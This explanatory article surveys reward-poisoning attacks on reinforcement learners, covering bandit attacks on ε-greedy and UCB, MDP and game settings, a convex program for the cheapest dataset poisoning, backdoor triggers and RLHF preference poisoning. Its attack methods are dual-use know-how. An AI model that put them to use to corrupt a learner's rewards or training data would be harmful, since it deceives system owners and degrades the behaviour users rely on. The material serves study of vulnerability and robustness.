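# Reward poisoning in reinforcement learning and multi-agent games

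## Background: from bandits to sequential decisions and games

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. The reward is the agent's only evidence about which action was right, so anyone who can change the reward can change what the agent learns. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards that an agent sees during training so that the agent adopts a behaviour the attacker has chosen.

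Outsiders can often tamper with the reward quite easily. Recommender systems take clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, and chatbots may take the mood of a user's reply (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*). Any user can fake these signals. In large systems, one module picks the action, another collects the reward and a third updates the learner. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places its attacker between these modules, where an insider could tamper with the reward.

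### The bandit problem and its attacker

The theory began with the simplest reinforcement learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, which is named after a row of slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms and receives a random reward, whose average (the arm's mean) it does not know. A pull does not affect later rewards. The learner's performance is measured by its regret, which is the total reward from pulling the best arm in all T rounds minus the total reward the learner received. If the best arm has mean 0.9, each pull of an arm with mean 0.5 adds 0.4 to the regret on average. A learner has to try the weaker arms often enough to recognise them as weaker, but good algorithms pull them so rarely that regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

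Two such algorithms matter here, ε-greedy and UCB1. The ε-greedy algorithm pulls the arm with the best average reward so far, except in a small and usually shrinking share of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, which adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each arm's average, where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is large for arms with few pulls, so UCB1 tries them again without needing random rounds.

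*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) bounds how often UCB1 pulls a worse arm with a short argument. Unless the samples are unlucky, UCB1 pulls a worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus exceeds the gap between its mean and the best arm's. After n pulls of the arm, twice the bonus is 2√(2 ln T / n), which shrinks to the size of the gap once n reaches 8 ln T / gap². UCB1 therefore pulls a worse arm at most about 8 ln T / gap² times, plus a small constant. Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples this bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gets 6 in place of 8 because it uses a slightly smaller bonus.

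Jun and colleagues put an attacker between the arms and this learner. In each round the learner pulls an arm, and the attacker sees both the choice and the true reward. The attacker then subtracts some amount α, often zero, and passes the result to the learner, who doesn't know about the attacker. The attacker has chosen a target arm, which is not the best one. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds and the attack cost, the sum of all |α|, is o(T). Here o(T) means any quantity that grows more slowly than T, such as √T or log T, but not T/100. A successful attacker therefore gets the learner to pull the target arm in nearly every round, at an average cost per round that tends to zero.

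An attacker can make a low-regret learner pull a target arm almost always by lowering the rewards the learner observes from the other arms. The attacker then has to alter rewards only when the learner pulls those other arms, which soon becomes rare. Raising the target arm's rewards instead means altering them almost every round, so the total alteration grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

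### A worked example

In an example with two arms, the mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, each reward is either 1 (a click) or 0 (no click), and the learner plays T = 1,000,000 rounds. Without an attack, UCB1 settles on the first arm. An attacker who knows both means wants it to settle on the second, and deletes some of the first arm's clicks. Deleting five in nine lowers that arm's mean to 0.4, and deleting eight in nine lowers it to 0.1. In both cases the second arm now looks best to the learner, and the bound of 8 ln T / gap² limits how often it returns to the first. The figures below use ln T ≈ 13.8.

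| First arm's mean after the attack | Gap to the target arm | Pulls of the first arm, at most about | Average change per pull | Total attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 11,050 | 0.5 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 690 | 0.8 | 550 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 440 | 0.9 | 400 |

The gentler attack requires ten times as much total change to the rewards. Lowering the first arm's mean to 0.4 reduces the change by 0.3 on each pull, but the smaller gap means the learner takes sixteen times as long to tell the arms apart. These figures are upper bounds, so the true totals may be lower, but the pattern does not depend on that. An attacker who left the first arm alone and raised the second above 0.9 would have to add more than 0.4 to the reward in almost every round, or about 400,000 in total.

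The learner's loss is of that order. In the attack that costs 550, the learner forgoes 0.4 in reward in each of more than 999,000 rounds. A longer run also favors the attacker. When the number of rounds grows a thousandfold, to a billion, the logarithm grows by half, so the bound on the cost rises only to about 830.

### What attackers can do without knowing the means

The example assumed that the attacker knows the means. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and prove that it succeeds with a total change to the rewards of order log T against any learner whose regret is of order log T. A real attacker would seldom know the means. Jun and colleagues also show that subtracting one fixed amount from every non-target arm works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap, so an attacker who has to guess may fail by subtracting too little or change the rewards more than necessary.

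Their own attacks estimate what they need along the way. Against ε-greedy, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to hold that arm's running average below the target arm's, with an allowance for sampling error. The allowance is 2β(N), where N is the number of pulls of the target arm and

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · ln(π²KN² / 3δ) ).

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and δ is the probability of failure the attacker accepts. With high probability, every arm's true average stays within β of its mean. The attacker cannot prevent the random pulls, but the learner chooses the target arm in all other rounds. If the exploration rate falls as 1/t, the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order (sum of the gaps) × log T, plus a smaller term for noise. The attack on UCB makes a further cut of Δ₀ below the allowance, and Δ₀ corresponds to the gap in the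 worked example. Each non-target arm is pulled at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T times, so a larger Δ₀ means fewer pulls.

In their simulations, with two arms whose means differ by 0.1, an ε-greedy learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the attack. A UCB learner pulled the worse arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 rounds without it. These are toy problems with artificial noise, so the results are better evidence for the theorems than for how any deployed system would behave.

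Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the further assumption that the attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs. In their attack, the attacker tracks the average true reward of each arm. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts from its reward the estimated gap to the target arm plus the error allowances β for both arms. Against any algorithm whose regret is of order log T with high probability, this attack makes the learner pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, at a cost again of order log T. In their simulations, this more general attack had a slightly higher cost than the tailored one of Jun and colleagues against ε-greedy, and a much higher cost against UCB.

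Liu and Shroff also studied offline attacks, in which the attacker changes a recorded batch of rewards before the learner updates on it, whereas the online attacks above change rewards one at a time. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, had already studied offline attacks on bandits whose best arm depends on a context, such as the reader's profile. For ordinary bandits, Liu and Shroff find the smallest offline attack by minimising the squared changes to the rewards, subject to the target arm coming out ahead by a set margin. For ε-greedy and UCB, this is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which always has a solution and can be solved with standard software. They tested the attacks on 1,000 random five-armed problems with 1,000 recorded rounds each, always targeting the worst arm. Every attack succeeded, and the size of the changes relative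 to the recorded rewards stayed below 10 percent for ε-greedy, 2 percent for UCB and 5 percent for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that picks arms by drawing from its current beliefs about them.

An attacker can manipulate UCB with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than log T. Jun and colleagues had noticed that an attacker who knows T in advance can keep the total to order √log T by making one very large early reduction. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reaches that order without knowing T. Each time the learner returns to a non-target arm, Zuo's attack lowers the arm's average by a geometrically growing amount, so the learner returns only about log log T times. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Attacking ε-greedy requires a total change of at least order log T, because random exploration brings the learner back to every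 arm however bad it looks.

### How far the bandit results reach

Liu and Shroff read their theorem as proof that no bandit algorithm is robust to an adaptive online attack. That is true of the attacker they describe, who sees the learner's choice before deciding what to change. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls such an adversary "strong". The robust bandit algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues published in 2018 does not contradict this result, because they assumed a weaker attacker, who must fix the changes for all arms before the learner picks. They also measured the corruption in a round by the largest of those changes, whichever arm the learner then pulls. Under these assumptions, the attacker in the worked example would have to prepare a change to the first arm in every round, in case the learner pulled it, so the total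 corruption would no longer be small and would grow in proportion to T.

The early attacks also assume an attacker with few practical limits. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that real attackers cannot intervene in every round, and that many systems accept only rewards within a fixed range, which rules out very large cuts. The range limit can make an attack much harder. If the target arm in the example had a mean of 0.05 instead of 0.5, even deleting every click on the first arm would leave a gap of only 0.05, and the bounds would rise to about 44,000 pulls and a cost of nearly 40,000. With a target mean of zero, there would be no gap.

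In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study this case in a related setting, where the attacker adds fake but valid records to the history from which a learner starts. They prove that when the target arm lies near the lower limit of the rewards, any attack on UCB whose cost is of the best possible order must devote a non-vanishing share of that cost to promoting the target arm, rather than only pushing down the others. The attacker can still keep the total cost sublinear, so bounded rewards change the method of attack more than they protect the learner.

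### States, policies and values

In most reinforcement learning problems, unlike in bandits, an action changes the situation the agent faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which extended offline reward poisoning from bandits to MDPs, gives a simple example with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0.

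A policy assigns an action to each state, for example "always stay" or "always move". The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much weight future rewards get. A reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Under "always stay", staying has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. Moving earns nothing now and 10 from the next step on, which is discounted to give a Q-value of 9. Q-values depend on the policy that follows. Under "always move", the agent earns nothing after the first step, so staying once has a Q-value of 1.

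For the best policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. The two numbers above fit it, since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10 and 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which here means staying. An attacker who wants another policy, the target policy, has to reorder the Q-values, and rewards are the means of doing it.

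### Several learners

With more than one agent, an agent's best action may or may not depend on what the others do. *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* (Wu, 2024) uses two textbook games to show the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose to keep silent or betray the other. If both keep silent, each loses 2, and if both betray, each loses 4. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses 1 and the silent one loses 5. Betraying reduces a prisoner's loss by 1 whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is a dominant strategy equilibrium, meaning that each player's action is best regardless of what the others do.

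The volunteer's dilemma has no such equilibrium. If at least one player volunteers, volunteers get 0 and everyone else gains 1; if nobody does, everyone loses 10. With three players, one volunteer and two free-riders form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. There are three equilibria of this kind, one for each possible volunteer, and the game doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

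A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, in which rewards and transitions depend on all the agents' actions together. For example, if two robots meet in a narrow corridor, whether one gets through depends on whether the other steps aside.

For repeated games, Wu assumes that each player is a no-regret learner, which is weaker and more realistic than assuming that players compute equilibria. A no-regret learner's average regret, meaning its extra loss per round compared with the best fixed action in hindsight, shrinks to zero. If total regret grows like √T, for instance, the average is 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. The comparison keeps the other players' actions fixed, although they might have reacted to a different choice. The assumption still helps an attacker because it limits how often a learner can choose a worse action. If one action beats all others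 by at least g in every round, a learner with total regret R can have chosen other actions at most R/g times. Attacks that steer the players of a repeated game depend on this bound, which comes from the same argument used for bandits.

### What changes beyond bandits

In an MDP, changing the reward in one state can change the value of actions in others. In the two-state example, raising the reward for staying in B from 1 to 1.12 makes staying there worth 11.2. Moving to B from A is then worth 0.9 × 11.2 = 10.08, while staying in A forever is worth 10, so the best action in A flips even though the attacker has not changed any reward in A. This small change has a large effect because the agent expects to collect the extra reward repeatedly. But the attacker then has to add 0.12 at every step the agent spends in B. Lowering the reward for staying in A by slightly more than 0.1 would also make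 moving the better choice, and it would require less total change because the attacker would alter nothing once the agent had left A. The attacker therefore has to consider where the agent will spend its time under the target policy, an issue that does not arise in a bandit.

A bandit learner can pull any arm in any round, but an agent in an MDP must reach a state before it can receive a reward there. An online attacker can therefore poison rewards only in the states that the agent visits. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states. The goal is at the right-hand end, and the attacker wants the agent, among other things, to walk into the wall when it is at the left-hand end. An agent that has learned to go right reaches the left-hand end only through random exploration. If it acts at random in a tenth of its steps, it goes left in one step out of twenty, so the chance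 of three left steps in a row is 1 in 8,000. In the worst case, the time an ε-greedy agent needs to try every action in every state grows exponentially with the number of states. The attacker can shorten this time by changing more rewards to lead the agent to the states that the attack depends on.

When several agents learn together, altering one agent's rewards also changes the problem that the others face. Suppose an attacker penalises one of the three players in a volunteer's dilemma for not volunteering, heavily enough that this player always volunteers. The other two then do best by free-riding, even though their own rewards have not changed. Wu stresses that a single agent has an optimal policy to aim at, whereas a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. If the target behaviour is only one of these equilibria, the learners might settle on another. The attacker therefore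 needs the target to be the only equilibrium, and preferably one that players can find without coordinating, which is why much of the work on games aims at dominant strategies.

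## Describing the threat: what the attacker can see, change and want

Any claim that a learner is vulnerable or safe depends on assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who can set rewards to any value may succeed where one who can only fake clicks fails. Researchers make different assumptions, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same environment and both be correct.

### Policy teaching

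An older line of work, policy teaching, studies nearly the same problem with a well-meaning party in place of the attacker. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider an interested party, such as a teacher who gives gold stars or a shop that offers discounts, who can reward an agent but cannot control its actions. The interested party adds rewards to states in the agent's MDP. These added rewards cannot be negative, and the discounted total of them that the agent expects to collect must stay within a budget.

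In the two-state example, where staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and γ = 0.9, a teacher might want the agent to leave A and then stay in B. Staying in A is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9, so the teacher has to add slightly more than 0.11 to the reward for each step in B. The discounted total of these additions is just over 1, the value the agent gives up by leaving. An attacker may also lower rewards, so it can avoid adding any.

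Zhang and Parkes prove that choosing the best behaviour to teach on a limited budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Inducing one behaviour chosen in advance is easier. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program for this when the teacher knows the agent's rewards, and standard software can solve it quickly. Most poisoning attacks start from a fixed target policy and so avoid the harder problem.

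A teacher may not know what the agent values. Zhang and Parkes have the teacher guess a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and discard the guess if the agent does something else. This took very few rounds in their experiments, on problems with up to 20 states and five actions.

### Access and knowledge

An offline attacker can plan more easily than an online one because all the data are available at once. Ma and colleagues prove that an offline attacker can force any target policy on a learner that estimates a model of the environment from the data. The proof requires that the data include every action in every state and that the attacker can change rewards to any value.

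An online attacker has to act before the later data exist, so it can misjudge the effect of an attack. In an example from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020), an attacker who wants to reduce the agent's total reward steers it towards an action that gives a lower immediate reward than another. Several steps later, that action leads to a state with a much higher reward.

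Online attackers can succeed with less total change to the rewards, though. An online learner soon stops choosing the actions whose rewards the attacker needs to alter, whereas a recorded dataset keeps all its records of those actions. To lower an action's average reward by 0.5, an offline attacker has to subtract a total of 50 if the dataset has 100 records of that action, and 500 if it has 1,000. Sublinear growth in the total change, the usual standard for an efficient online attack, is therefore a poor standard for offline attacks.

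The attacker's knowledge also matters, but papers label it differently. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the MDP and sees the learner's current Q-values at every step. Sun and colleagues call an attacker with that much knowledge omniscient, and use "white-box" for one who knows the learner but not the environment. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) still assumes that the attacker knows which states each action can lead to.

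Limited knowledge makes an attack harder but not impossible. The black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues observes the exchange between learner and environment and builds an imitation of the learner's policy to predict how the learner will react to altered data. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove that if rewards can take any value, an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the algorithm can force any target policy. The total change is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against any learner whose regret is of that order.

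A safety guarantee is most valuable if it holds even against an attacker who knows everything, whereas an attack is the best evidence of vulnerability when it requires little knowledge. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove their results for a white-box attacker and rely on experiments for the black-box version.

### The goal and the range of rewards

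The attacker may care about only a few states. Zhang and colleagues allow partial target policies, which list acceptable actions for some states and allow any action in the rest. A partial target is easier to force than a full one, sometimes much easier.

Suppose that all rewards in the two-state example must lie between 0 and 1. If the attacker only wants the agent to leave A, it need only cut the reward for staying there to anything below 0.9. If the attacker wants the agent to move in both states, the agent will earn 0 at every step, so staying must earn less than 0 to look worse. Rewards can't go that low, and at exactly 0 the two actions tie. The attacker could raise the reward for moving instead, but would then have to keep altering rewards for as long as the agent obeyed.

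Rangi and colleagues prove that this obstacle extends beyond the example. When altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, some environments have target policies that no reward attack can achieve without changing the rewards of target actions. An attacker who wants a sublinear total cost has to leave those rewards alone, so these policies are out of reach. A limited range does not protect every environment, however, since the attacker in the example can still get the agent to leave A.

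Papers also differ on the states in which the agent must follow the target policy. Rangi and colleagues require the target policy to be best in every state and at every step. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require this only in states that the agent can reach by following the target policy. If the agent starts in state B and the target is to stay there, its behavior in state A doesn't matter under the second definition. An attack can therefore succeed under that definition and fail under the first.

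Some attackers have no target policy and only want to reduce the learner's reward. Any sufficiently bad policy meets this goal, so a system that resists one particular target may still suffer damage. But Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the environment must first find out which behaviour is worst, which is as hard as the learner's own problem, and then lead the learner to it.

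### Measuring the cost

Researchers measure attacks by the total change to the rewards, the largest single change or the number of altered rewards. These measures can rank the same attacks very differently. Suppose an agent in the two-state example takes a million steps and stays in A for 1,000 of them before it settles in B. Each attack in the table makes leaving A better than staying there by about 0.4.

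| Attack | Largest single change | Altered rewards | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reward for staying in A by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Raise the reward for staying in B by 0.56 | 0.56 | 999,000 | about 560,000 |

The largest single change is nearly the same in both rows, although the second attack requires more than a thousand times as much change in total. Zhang and colleagues limit only the size of each change, and they define the attack cost as the number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy. An attack can therefore be feasible by their definition and still alter rewards forever. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the total change to be sublinear, so they could class the same environment as robust.

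For recorded data, how the change an attacker needs to make grows with the size of the dataset depends on how that change is measured. Ma and colleagues give an upper bound on the smallest change that works. If the dataset becomes a hundred times as large, their bound rises a hundredfold for the total change and tenfold for the square root of the summed squares, but stays the same for the largest single change.

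Counting alterations makes sense when each one takes effort, such as creating a fake account. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training rounds that the attacker may alter and the amount of change within each. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) count how many recorded human preferences the attacker reverses.

### Practices and attacks that resemble reward poisoning

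Reward shaping also alters rewards on purpose, but its aim is to help the agent learn the original task faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which alterations leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel out except for −Φ of the starting state. All actions in a state therefore lose the same amount of value, and their order stays the same.

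With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5 in the two-state example, the reward for moving from A to B rises from 0 to 4.5. The reward for staying in B falls from 1 to 0.5, and the reward for moving back to A becomes −5. Staying in A is still worth 10 and leaving is still worth 9. This shaping changes one reward by 5 without affecting the best policy, whereas lowering the reward for staying in A by 0.11 would change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of alteration is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

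Test-time attacks change what a trained agent perceives without changing its policy. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who alters pixels in the game of Pong so that the agent moves its paddle the wrong way. When the attacker stops, the agent plays as before, whereas an agent that has learned from poisoned rewards keeps its bad policy. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that most attacks on agents with neural networks target states and observations, and relatively few target rewards.

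Reward poisoning can happen at test time as well as during training if the agent keeps learning after its release. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their recent actions and rewards, without changing their network. The attacker corrupts a fraction of those rewards, and the agent performs worse because it learns from them.

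An attacker may also tamper with states, actions or transitions. Sun and colleagues describe a recommender system in which faking or blocking a click alters the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age alters the state, and adding an item to the recommendations alters the action. Replacing an action changes the agent's next state as well as what it learns. Rangi and colleagues prove that, when rewards lie in a fixed range, an attacker who can alter both actions and rewards can force policies that neither method can force alone.

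A backdoor makes an agent take a target action chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears, such as a small mark in an image, but behave normally otherwise. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker plants the trigger in a share of the states during training and sets the rewards there so that the target action is always best. The attacker therefore needs access to the states as well as the rewards. A backdoor is harder to notice than ordinary reward poisoning because the owner may never test the agent with the trigger present.

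An opponent who plays badly on purpose can also teach an agent bad habits, for example by always falling for the same weak move. The agent's rewards are unaltered and correctly record who won. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on trained agents, likewise separate adversaries who act through their own moves from those who tamper with an agent's observations, actions or messages. Fake clicks are a borderline case, since the system correctly records a click that took place. Sun and colleagues count them as reward poisoning, which is reasonable because the system treats a click as a sign of interest and the attacker has none.

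### Who could alter the rewards

Users have the easiest access but usually the least control. An ordinary user who fakes a click or an angry reply doesn't see the learner's Q-values, supplies only a small part of the feedback, and can give only ratings that the system accepts. Results that assume a white-box attacker who can set rewards without limit therefore overstate what a user can do, even one with many fake accounts.

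Whoever runs a simulator is in a much stronger position, because they know the environment and produce every reward. This makes them close to the white-box online attacker of the theory. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example of their threat model. Someone who publishes a shared dataset can alter any reward in it, but has to predict how others will train on it and cannot react to what their agents learn.

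Outsiders might also intercept the connection between the learner and its environment. Rangi and colleagues suggest that poachers could falsify the feedback to a system that coordinates drones in a conservation area. Like Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, they present these cases as hypothetical.

Zhang and colleagues cite a real case, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft suspended its Twitter account within 16 hours, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people it talked to. It also reported that Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me", a trick that requires no learning. Microsoft attributed the messages to a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability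 but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not say what the vulnerability was.

The Tay case shows that strangers will work together to corrupt a public system that learns from them. It is weak evidence that anyone has poisoned the rewards of a deployed reinforcement learner, because none of this establishes that Tay learned from rewards, let alone that users manipulated them.

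## Finding the smallest change to a recorded dataset

An offline attacker who knows how the learner will process a dataset can calculate the smallest change that achieves the attack's goal before altering any data. Ma and colleagues showed how to do this for a learner that first estimates a model of the environment from the data and then computes the best policy for that model. Control engineers call this kind of learning certainty equivalence, because the learner plans as if its estimates were certain.

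Each record lists a state, an action, a reward and the next state. From the records of action a in state s, the learner computes P̂(s′ | s, a), the share that lead to s′, as its estimate of the transition probability, and R̂(s, a), the average reward, as its estimate of the reward. The attacker changes only rewards, so the transition estimates stay the same and the attacker can compute them in advance.

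### From a two-level problem to a convex program

The attacker wants the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy the learner's only best policy. In this form the problem has two levels, because the attacker has to solve the learner's planning problem to find out what any given set of altered rewards would teach. Ma and colleagues remove the inner problem by stating directly, as conditions on Q-values, what it means for the target to be best. Let r⁰ be the recorded rewards, r the altered ones and π†(s) the target action in state s. The attacker minimises

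‖r − r⁰‖_α

subject to three sets of constraints, for every state s and action a:

- Averaging: R̂(s, a) = the average of the altered rewards in the records of a in s
- Bellman: Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Margin: Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every a other than π†(s)

The number α determines how the attack cost is measured. The cost is the total change when α is 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean cost) when α is 2, and the largest single change when α is infinity.

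The averaging constraint reflects how the learner estimates rewards from the altered data, which is by averaging the records for each state and action. Only these averages matter, so the attacker can always make the smallest change by shifting the rewards in all records of the same pair by the same amount. If the attack is measured by total change, putting the combined shift on one record gives the same total.

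The Bellman constraint ties the rewards to the Q-values. The usual Bellman equation contains a maximum over the next actions, which would make the problem hard to solve. This constraint instead uses the Q-value of the target action, which equals the maximum because the margin constraint guarantees that the target action has the highest Q-value in every state.

The margin ε has to be positive so that a smallest attack exists. If the target action only had to beat the others by some unspecified amount, the attacker could always make the change a little smaller. The margin also protects the attack against small errors, because the target action still has the highest Q-value as long as the learner's Q-values are off by less than ε/2.

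The constraints are linear and the size of the change is a convex function of the rewards, so the problem is a convex program. Any solution that no small adjustment can improve is therefore the best overall, and standard software can find it.

### Why some change of rewards always works

The proof that an offline attacker can force any target policy applies to a learner with a separate estimate for every state and action. It reads the Bellman equation backwards:

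R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

This formula gives the only table of rewards that produces a given table of Q-values. Each table of rewards also leads to exactly one table of Q-values, because each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the difference between two candidate tables to at most γ times its previous size. The attacker can therefore choose any Q-table that gives the target actions the highest values and use the formula to compute the rewards.

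The simplest choice gives every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. The rewards that produce these values are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. This method works in any environment with a finite table, but it doesn't use the recorded rewards, so it may change them more than necessary.

The method of Ma and colleagues is more useful for finding the smallest change to the rewards that produces a given policy than for showing that an attacker can produce it. As a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, pointed out to them, full control over the rewards obviously allows any policy.

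### The two-state example

In the two-state example, again with γ = 0.9, the dataset has four records, one for each action in each state. The attacker's target is "always move", with a margin of 1, and the size of a change is measured by Euclidean distance. The smallest change that achieves the target swaps the rewards.

| Action, in either state | Clean reward | Clean Q-value | Altered reward | Q-value after the attack |
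|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the Euclidean cost is √4 = 2. The constraints show that nothing cheaper will do. For this target, the Bellman and margin constraints in state A reduce to

(R(A, move) + 0.9 · R(B, move)) / 1.9 ≥ R(A, stay) + 1,

and state B gives the same condition with the letters exchanged. Adding the two conditions shows that the rewards for moving must together exceed the rewards for staying by at least 2. In the clean data they fall short by 2, so the four changes must add up to at least 4. The Euclidean cost of a total of 4 is smallest when all four changes are equal. The simple recipe above, with rewards of 0.1 and −0.9, would cost 2.69.

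Half of the attack's change to the rewards serves only to create the margin. With a margin of ε, the same argument gives a change of size 1 + ε, so an attacker who accepts a tiny margin needs a change only slightly larger than 1. Anyone using the program to judge a dataset's safety should therefore set the margin close to zero, because a large margin makes the dataset look harder to attack than it is.

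The swap also keeps all rewards between 0 and 1, a range in which an online attacker could not force "always move" at sublinear cost. This difficulty disappears offline because the number of records is fixed. An attacker who faces such a limit on rewards can add it to the program as another linear constraint, and the software will report whether any attack satisfies all the constraints.

The number of records for each state-action pair can change which rewards the attacker should alter. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to leave A and then stay in B, again with a margin of 1. With one record per pair, the smallest total change is 1.1, achieved by lowering the reward for staying in A. If the dataset has 100 records of staying in A and one of each other pair, that attack takes a total change of 110, while raising the single reward for staying in B by 1.22 has the same effect. Raising the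 reward of a target action can therefore require less total change offline, even though it usually requires more online.

### The bounds and the gap between them

Ma and colleagues also bound the cost without solving the program:

½ (1 − γ) · Δ · n^(1/α) ≤ smallest cost ≤ ½ (1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/α).

Here T is the number of records in the dataset, and n is the number that contain the rarest state-action pair. Δ measures how far the clean data are from supporting the target. In each state, one takes the highest Q-value among the other actions, subtracts the target action's Q-value and adds ε. Δ is the largest of these numbers, or 0 if none is positive.

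The lower bound follows from the state where the target action's Q-value is furthest below the best action's. To close a gap of Δ between two Q-values, the attack must move at least one of them by at least Δ/2. Changing the rewards by x can move a Q-value by at most x/(1 − γ), which happens when the agent collects the changed reward at every later step. Some state-action pair's average reward must therefore change by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2, and that pair has at least n records.

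The upper bound comes from raising the clean Q-values of all target actions by Δ/2 and lowering the others by Δ/2. A reward equals a Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state. The Q-value and the next state's value each change by at most Δ/2, so no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2.

In the two-state example, Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8, while the true minimum is 2. The attack used to prove the upper bound is the optimal swap. The upper bound is still nearly twice the true minimum because it allows for a change in the value of the next state, which here stays at 10. The lower bound is far too low because it assumes that the attacker can exploit repeated rewards. Under "always move", staying once only delays the same future by a step, so raising future rewards increases the value of both actions almost equally.

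The gap matters because two targets with the same bounds can require changes of very different sizes. The target "leave A, then stay in B" also has a Δ of 2 and hence the same bounds, but it requires a change with a Euclidean size of only 0.82. At a margin near zero, forcing "always move" requires a change of just over 1, while forcing the agent to leave A requires one of about 0.07. The bounds cannot distinguish these two cases, but an audit that caught any change larger than 0.5 would protect the dataset from only the first attack.

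The upper bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (T/n)^(1/α) times the lower bound, a ratio of 38 in the example. In a larger problem with γ = 0.99, a million records and 100 records of the rarest pair, the ratio is almost 20,000 for the Euclidean norm. The bounds are enough for an assessor only if both fall on the same side of the relevant threshold. Otherwise, the assessor has to solve the program.

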